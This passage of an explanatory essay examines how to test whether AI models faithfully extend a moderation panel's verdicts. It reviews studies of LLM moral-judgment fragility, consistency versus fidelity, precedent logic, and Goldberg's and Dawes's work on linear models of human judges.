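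Collecting more verdicts on each version is much cheaper. Suppose five panel members share a usual verdict on a post and each departs from it 10% of the time. Their majority departs from it only 0.9% of the time, so the majority verdict changes on 1.7% of control pairs. A tester with a limited budget should prefer 50 pairs decided by the whole panel to 250 pairs decided by one member, at least when the members largely agree.

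Ratings have a similar problem. If each version's ratings have reliability $r$, the two versions' ratings correlate at $r_{12}$, and both are equally spread out, then the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{r - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

With a reliability of 0.9 per rating and a correlation of 0.8 between versions, the reliability of the difference is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. Subtracting one rating from the other removes most of what the two versions have in common but keeps the errors of both. Even perfect predictions of the true changes would correlate with the observed changes at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. If the reliability of each rating rose to 0.95, the correlation between versions would also rise to about 0.844, because the ratings would contain less error. The reliability of the difference would then be 0.68, and the highest possible correlation 0.82.

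This is a problem for the kidnapping study. Each person saw only one of the four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version if the groups were equal. When people are evenly split, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, as large as the average change the researchers were measuring. The weak correlations between people's changes and the models' may therefore be largely due to the survey's small size. The survey for the 30 reworded scenarios had nearly six times as many people per version and much larger changes, so this kind of noise affects its results far less.

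### Edits that shouldn't matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) focused on edits that keep the moral conflict the same, whereas the studies described so far mostly changed features that should affect a verdict. They took 2,939 dilemmas posted on r/AmItheAsshole in early 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit each one in 11 ways. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original.

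| Kind of edit | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Change a trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add that everyone the narrator asked took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retell the story in the third person | 24.3% |

More than half of the flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped at least three times as often as verdicts that blamed the other person, which suggests that the edits mostly changed verdicts in close cases.

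Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the flips after surface edits as noise, because the models' verdicts also varied between runs on 4–13% of the unedited dilemmas. But that range counts every dilemma on which three runs weren't unanimous, while a flip is a single run that differs from the most common verdict of three. If runs that disagree usually split two to one, another run on the unedited text would differ from the most common verdict on a third to two-thirds as many dilemmas. For GPT-4.1, that is 1.3–2.6%, well below the 7.3% of its verdicts that flipped after surface edits. Noise could explain the surface flips only for DeepSeek, where the estimate is 4.5–8.9% and 8.2% of verdicts flipped. A better control would have been one extra run on each original dilemma, scored exactly like the edited versions. Some of the flips beyond those expected from noise may also be reasonable, since one of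 the surface edits deleted a sentence that could have been relevant.

The flips after changes in point of view are too frequent to be noise, but their cause is less clear because the researchers also tailored the evaluation prompts to each format. Some flips may have come from the prompt. In a separate test, moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited dilemmas. A tester should therefore keep everything except the edit identical in both halves of a pair.

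The persuasion edits add something that could count as evidence about who is to blame. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was in the wrong. When the edit replaced this question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Many people might also blame a man who seems so sure of himself. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that all kept the central conflict, but nobody collected human verdicts on the edited versions. The study therefore shows how often the models' verdicts change, but not how often they change when people's wouldn't.

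Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed irrelevant material before moral questions instead of editing the case. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, equally divided between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text was about a picnic, for example, and another was about a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

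The neutral texts show how much of the drop comes from adding any text at all. The average gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was only a little over 10 points even in the model where it was widest, so most of Llama's drop had little to do with unpleasantness. Llama 3.2 3B is also a very small model, and the texts had no significant effect on verdicts about other people's conduct for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study.

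Irrelevant details influence people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near the noise of a lawnmower. If a moderation panel is harsher towards posts with spelling mistakes, a model that predicts its next votes should be harsher too, but a model of the panel's considered view probably shouldn't be, since the members might be embarrassed to learn what they had been doing. To find out whether the members stand by the difference, the tester can have them judge each post with and without the mistakes, then show them where their verdicts differed.

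## Why a consistent extension can still be unfaithful

The study of edited Reddit dilemmas counted how often models changed their verdicts, but nobody asked people to judge the edited versions, so it measured *consistency*, which is how well a method's verdicts agree with one another. Researchers often measure consistency because it doesn't require judges. A site can run a model twice on 10,000 posts overnight, but getting its panel to decide even 50 of them takes considerable work. Researchers measure at least four kinds of consistency, and a method can have one without the others.

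| Kind of consistency | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeats | Verdicts on the same post in two identical runs | The model removes a post on Monday and keeps it on Tuesday |
| Across presentation | Verdicts on the same post in a different order or wording | The model keeps a post only when "keep" is the first option listed |
| Between deciders | Verdicts of two people or models using the same method | Two moderators read the same precedents and disagree |
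| With precedent | A new verdict and the verdicts on earlier cases | The model keeps a post that is worse than one the panel removed |

### How much consistency reveals about fidelity

Suppose two runs of a model each match the panel's keep-or-remove verdicts on a share $a$ of posts. Each run is wrong on a share $1-a$, so at least one of them is wrong on at most $2(1-a)$ of the posts. On all the other posts both give the panel's verdict, so they agree with each other at least

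$$1-2(1-a) = 2a-1$$

of the time. Two runs that are each 90% faithful must agree on at least 80% of posts.

A model's judgments can be consistent with each other without being faithful to the panel's. For example, a model could be fully consistent but disagree with the panel on every post, if it always made the opposite decision about whether to keep or remove it.

When two runs disagree on a keep-or-remove question, exactly one of them matches the panel. So if they agree on a share $c$ of posts, their average fidelity must lie within these limits:

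$$\frac{1-c}{2} \;\le\; \text{average fidelity} \;\le\; \frac{1+c}{2}$$

If the runs agree 60% of the time, average fidelity is between 20% and 80%. If they agree 90% of the time, it is between 5% and 95%. The range widens as the model gets more consistent, because a consistent model can be consistently right or consistently wrong. Repeated runs can therefore show that a model isn't faithful enough, but not that it is. For example, a site that needs 85% fidelity can reject, without consulting the panel, a model whose runs agree only 60% of the time.

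Making a model more consistent can make it less faithful. Suppose a model gives the panel's verdict 80% of the time on one group of posts and 20% of the time on the rest. For any post, two runs give the same verdict 68% of the time. If the model is set to always give its more common verdict on each post, that figure rises to 100%. If 70% of the posts are in the first group, the share of verdicts that match the panel's also rises, from 62% to 70%. If only 40% are, that share falls from 44% to 40%.

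### What precedents leave open

Consistency with precedent looks more promising, because the precedents are the panel's own verdicts. The philosopher John Horty made this idea exact in his *result model*. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if no difference between the two makes the new case weaker for that outcome. If the panel removed a post for one insult, it must also remove a post that adds a threat to the same insult. A set of decisions is consistent if none of them violates this constraint.

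Take posts with two features that both count towards removal: the post may contain an insult, and it may name a private person. Suppose the panel has kept a post with neither feature and removed one with both. A post with only an insult has less against it than the removed post and more against it than the kept one, so neither precedent forces a verdict. The same is true of a post that only names someone. That leaves four ways to decide the two open cases:

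| Insult | Names a person | Panel | Extension A | Extension B | Extension C | Extension D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Not decided | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| No | Yes | Not decided | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Yes | Yes | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |

All four extensions fit every precedent and satisfy Horty's constraint. Whatever the panel would say about the two open cases, one extension matches it on both, two match it on one, and one is wrong about both. Checking the extensions against the precedents can't show which is which, so the only way to find out is to ask the panel about a post with just one of the features.

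The number of extensions that satisfy the constraint grows rapidly with the number of features. If the panel has decided only posts that have none or all of the features, 18 extensions are possible with three features, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Each further verdict rules some out, but a great many will remain even after a panel has decided 200 posts with dozens of relevant features.

Written reasons rule out more extensions than outcomes alone. Horty's *reason model*, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes alongside the result model, also records which features the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. If the panel said it removed the post because of the insult, then a post with only an insult must also be removed, which leaves only extensions B and D.

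Precedents can also contradict one another. Suppose the panel removed one post and later kept another that was worse in every respect. A third post that is at least as bad as the removed one, but no worse than the kept one, must then be both removed and kept. Courts can resolve such conflicts by rank or date, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) formally models both the court that hears each case and the order of cases in time. A panel of equals has only the dates, and the later vote may be the mistaken one. Since people depart from their usual answers on close calls, 200 real verdicts will probably contain a few such conflicts. A method that requires consistency must then contradict some of the verdicts it was given.

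### Training a model to be consistent

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) report an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one kind of consistency improved but the quality of moral judgment did not. They tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They extracted 156 dilemmas between two duties from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties. The model, a small version of Gemma 4, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it chose. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

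The researchers tested the model before and after training on three existing collections of moral questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

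By the formula above, the drop in order-driven changes raised the highest possible fidelity to any panel, averaged over the two orders, from 92.9% to 96.7%. But that is only an upper limit, and nothing else in the table improved by much. Accuracy on fables fell slightly, probably not because of chance in the choice of fables, since the 95% interval for the fall is 1.5 to 4.8 points. The model scored its own answers for acceptance of framing, but a larger model rescored them and its scores also showed an increase, of 4.3 points.

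Siding with the storyteller is a form of inconsistency, since the test presents the same conflict from each side and a model fails if it takes the narrator's side both times. So the experiment also shows that fixing one kind of inconsistency across presentations can leave another almost unchanged. The gain didn't extend to every kind of reordering either. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

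De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on whatever premise is easiest to find, which is usually the one in the user's question. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, had the same side effect on a larger scale. It cut order-driven changes to 2.1% and siding with the storyteller to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. It also called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5.

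The model has only about 4.5 billion active parameters, and the researchers trained each version once. Two variants of the training gave the same pattern, but larger models may behave differently. The study also doesn't measure fidelity, because no identifiable people gave verdicts for the model to extend. Instead, the test counts a fable's accepted moral as the correct answer and accepting the user's framing as a failure. If a panel of judges usually sided with the storyteller, a faithful extension of their verdicts would do so too. The result is good evidence that consistency can improve without other qualities improving, but not that the model moved away from any particular judges' verdicts.

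### Precedents that make people agree

The 2023 version of *Case Law Grounding* reports an experiment that measured both agreement and accuracy in the same group of deciders. In it, 156 crowd workers judged either quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole or comments that Reddit moderators had kept or removed. Each worker decided six cases, using either the community's written rules or similar past cases. As in the 2025 version, the precedents they chose were binding. Five workers judged each case by each method. The researchers measured agreement among them with *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two deciders.

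| | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with precedents | Kappa with rules | Kappa with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 49.6% | 59.2% | −0.132 | 0.131 |
| Comments | 50.8% | 61.7% | −0.105 | 0.328 |

Accuracy rose by 9.6 points for quarrels, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.063), and by 10.9 points for comments, which was (p ≈ 0.027). Kappa rose by 0.263 for quarrels and 0.433 for comments. Consistency (kappa) and fidelity (accuracy) both improved, but by different amounts. The two measures use different scales, but kappa can be roughly converted to percent agreement by assuming that workers used both verdicts equally often. On that assumption, two workers agreed on about 45% of comments with rules and 66% with precedents, so agreement on comments rose by about 22 points, twice as much as accuracy.

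Much of this agreement came from shared mistakes. If each worker had an independent 61.7% chance of being right about every comment, two workers would have agreed only 53% of the time. They agreed more often because they tended to get the same comments right and the same ones wrong. This is unsurprising because all the workers on a case could draw on the same retrieved precedents.

Chen and Zhang deliberately picked cases on which a vote among the most similar past cases was right no more than half the time. If every worker had accepted the ten nearest cases as precedents, they would all have given the same verdict on each case. Their agreement, measured by kappa, would have been perfect, but their accuracy would have been at most 50%. The workers did better because they rejected some of the retrieved cases.

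The workers also gave free verdicts after seeing the precedents. These were right on 53.7% of quarrels and 47.9% of comments, and they agreed with one another much less than the binding verdicts did. Keeping the workers' own opinions out of the result raises consistency almost automatically, but it raises fidelity only if the retrieved cases predict well what the community would say.

### Rankings that hold only on average

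Another form of consistency is *transitivity*. If someone thinks that breaking a promise is worse than lying and that lying is worse than gossiping, she should also think that breaking a promise is worse than gossiping. When choices always fit together in this way, a single ranking can explain all of them.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers wrote a one-sentence example for each of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model chose the morally worse example in each of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers repeated this with examples at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

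In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking. Only 8 sets followed a ranking with the model at least 90% certain about every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two examples changed the model's ranking or the way its choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

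These tests are strict. If each choice were a coin toss, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking, so 36 out of 60 is strong evidence that the models' choices have some structure. A ranking also counts as changed even if only two neighbouring items swap. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probability of each answer at the first word. Models that reason before answering may do better.

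When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two at the ends. Yet for three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. If a site tests the average of 12 differently worded runs but uses a single run for each post, it hasn't tested the method it uses.

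A transitive extension can also be unfaithful. A model that ranked the seven wrongs in the reverse of the panel's order would be transitive but would differ from the panel on all 21 pairs. Majority votes can be intransitive, so a faithful extension may have to be intransitive too. Suppose one judge ranks three posts A, B, C from worst to least bad, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Any single ranking of the posts will contradict the majority on at least one pair.

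### Models that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists studying expert predictions have made a serious argument that a consistent model of a judge can be better than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observed that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction make him judge identical cases differently, and these random errors can only make his predictions worse. A formula fitted to his judgments gives the same answer every time, so it might keep his knowledge and remove his random errors, even though it is fitted without information about which of his judgments were right.

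The *lens model equation* shows when this works. Suppose a judge predicts an outcome from a set of measurements, or cues. One linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues, and another predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. Then the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcome is

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All five numbers are correlations. $R_e$ is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, and $R_s$ is how well the other formula predicts the judge. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures whether the judge weights the cues sensibly. $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas miss, so it is positive if the judge has some valid insight that a linear formula can't express.

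The formula fitted to the judge correlates with the outcome at $r_m = G\,R_e$. It beats the judge by

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left-hand term is what the formula gains by being perfectly regular, and the right-hand term is what it loses by dropping the judge's other insights.

Goldberg applied this to 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The formula's predictions correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses at 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologist's ratings. The formula's regularity added about 0.07 to the correlation, and the loss of the psychologist's insight subtracted about 0.05.

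The formulas outperformed 86% of the psychologists they were modelled on. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. But the typical gain was small, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy more, giving a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. A site with a five-member panel may likewise gain more from collecting all five votes than from modelling one member.

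The effect extends beyond Goldberg's psychologists. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) lists five studies, including Goldberg's, and in each the formula beat the average judge. The one published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers who predicted which firms would go bankrupt. Most at first seemed to beat their formulas, but after Goldberg rescaled the skewed financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they modelled. The lens model has since become a standard tool. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth) analyses lens model statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers.

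Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also built formulas with random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. Comparing these formulas with the other methods changes the meaning of the results above. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
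|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses under a fixed formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better every time. So a formula can beat a judge without reflecting anything of her judgment except which cues to look at. Dawes points out that the formula would have to beat weights obtained in some other way to show that it captures the judge's valid expertise.

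All of these studies also scored the judge and the formula against something other than the judge's own opinions, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Even the faculty ratings, which are opinions, came from other people who had since taught the students. A moderation panel usually has no outside measure like these. If the panel keeps a crude joke and a model removes it, no later event will show that the model was right. When the panel's verdicts are the standard, a model can't be more accurate than the panel.

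Dawes does describe one value question, from Denver in the 1970s. The police wanted a new bullet that would stop attackers more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted all three equally. This picked out a bullet that did better than the old one on every count, and all the parties accepted it. It was a good compromise between conflicting priorities, but it didn't extend anybody's verdicts.

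### Whether smoothing recovers the judge's considered view

Defenders of consistent models can still reasonably reply that a judge's individual votes aren't the right standard. If a panel member would keep a joke nine times out of ten but removed it on the day of the test, a model that keeps it is closer to her real view than her recorded vote is. Removing this random variation from her votes would then bring the extension closer to what she would say on reflection.

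A model that had learned a judge's usual rating of every post would predict her next ratings better than her own last ratings do. Suppose her ratings have a reliability of 0.8, so her ratings in March correlate at 0.8 with her ratings of the same posts in April. The model's predictions would correlate with the April ratings at $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. Goldberg reports that simple formulas often predict a judge about as well as her own reliability allows, which would put them roughly level with her last ratings.

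A formula treats everything it can't express as noise. Suppose a panel member always removes crude insults unless the target is a friend. If the formula can't represent that exception, it will leave it out, even though she would make it every time. In Goldberg's study, insights that the linear formula missed accounted for about a sixth of the psychologists' accuracy (0.046 of 0.287).

Smoothing a judge's votes does not remove a stable bias, such as harshness towards spelling mistakes, and a model of those votes may show the bias more reliably than she does. Her usual verdict is easier to recover than the one she would reach after careful thought, and the two may differ.

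A site can test whether a model recovers a judge's usual verdicts by having her vote again on posts where it contradicted her. Suppose she departs from her usual verdict 10% of the time, and the model gives her usual verdict in a share $w$ of these disputes. Her new vote will side with the model in a share

$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$$

of them. If she sides with the model on 58 of 100 disputed posts, $w$ is 60%, and on those posts the model is a better guide to her usual verdict than her recorded vote was. If the model had contradicted her at random, she would side with it only 18% of the time, which is how often she reverses herself anyway.

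The disputed posts will probably be closer calls than most, and she may depart from her usual verdict more often on those. If she does so 30% of the time, she would side with a random contradiction in 42% of disputes. She should therefore also vote again on equally close posts where the model agreed with her, so the tester can measure how often she reverses herself on those.

This test should also include Dawes's comparison. The tester can fit the same kind of model to another member's votes, or give every feature equal weight, and see how often the judge sides with that model when it contradicts her recorded verdicts. If she does so as often as she sides with the model fitted to her own votes, the smoothing has moved her verdicts towards ordinary opinion, and her model has not recovered anything particular to her.

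To test for a judge's considered view, the tester could show her the verdict she recorded and the model's verdict in random order, each with the best case for it, and ask her to choose without telling her which was hers. On other posts, where the model agreed with her, she should choose between their shared verdict and the opposite one. If she rejects her recorded verdict much more often on the disputed posts than on equally close posts where the model agreed with her, the model has probably found verdicts that she prefers on reflection. She should vote on the same posts again a few weeks later, without the arguments, to show whether the preference lasts.
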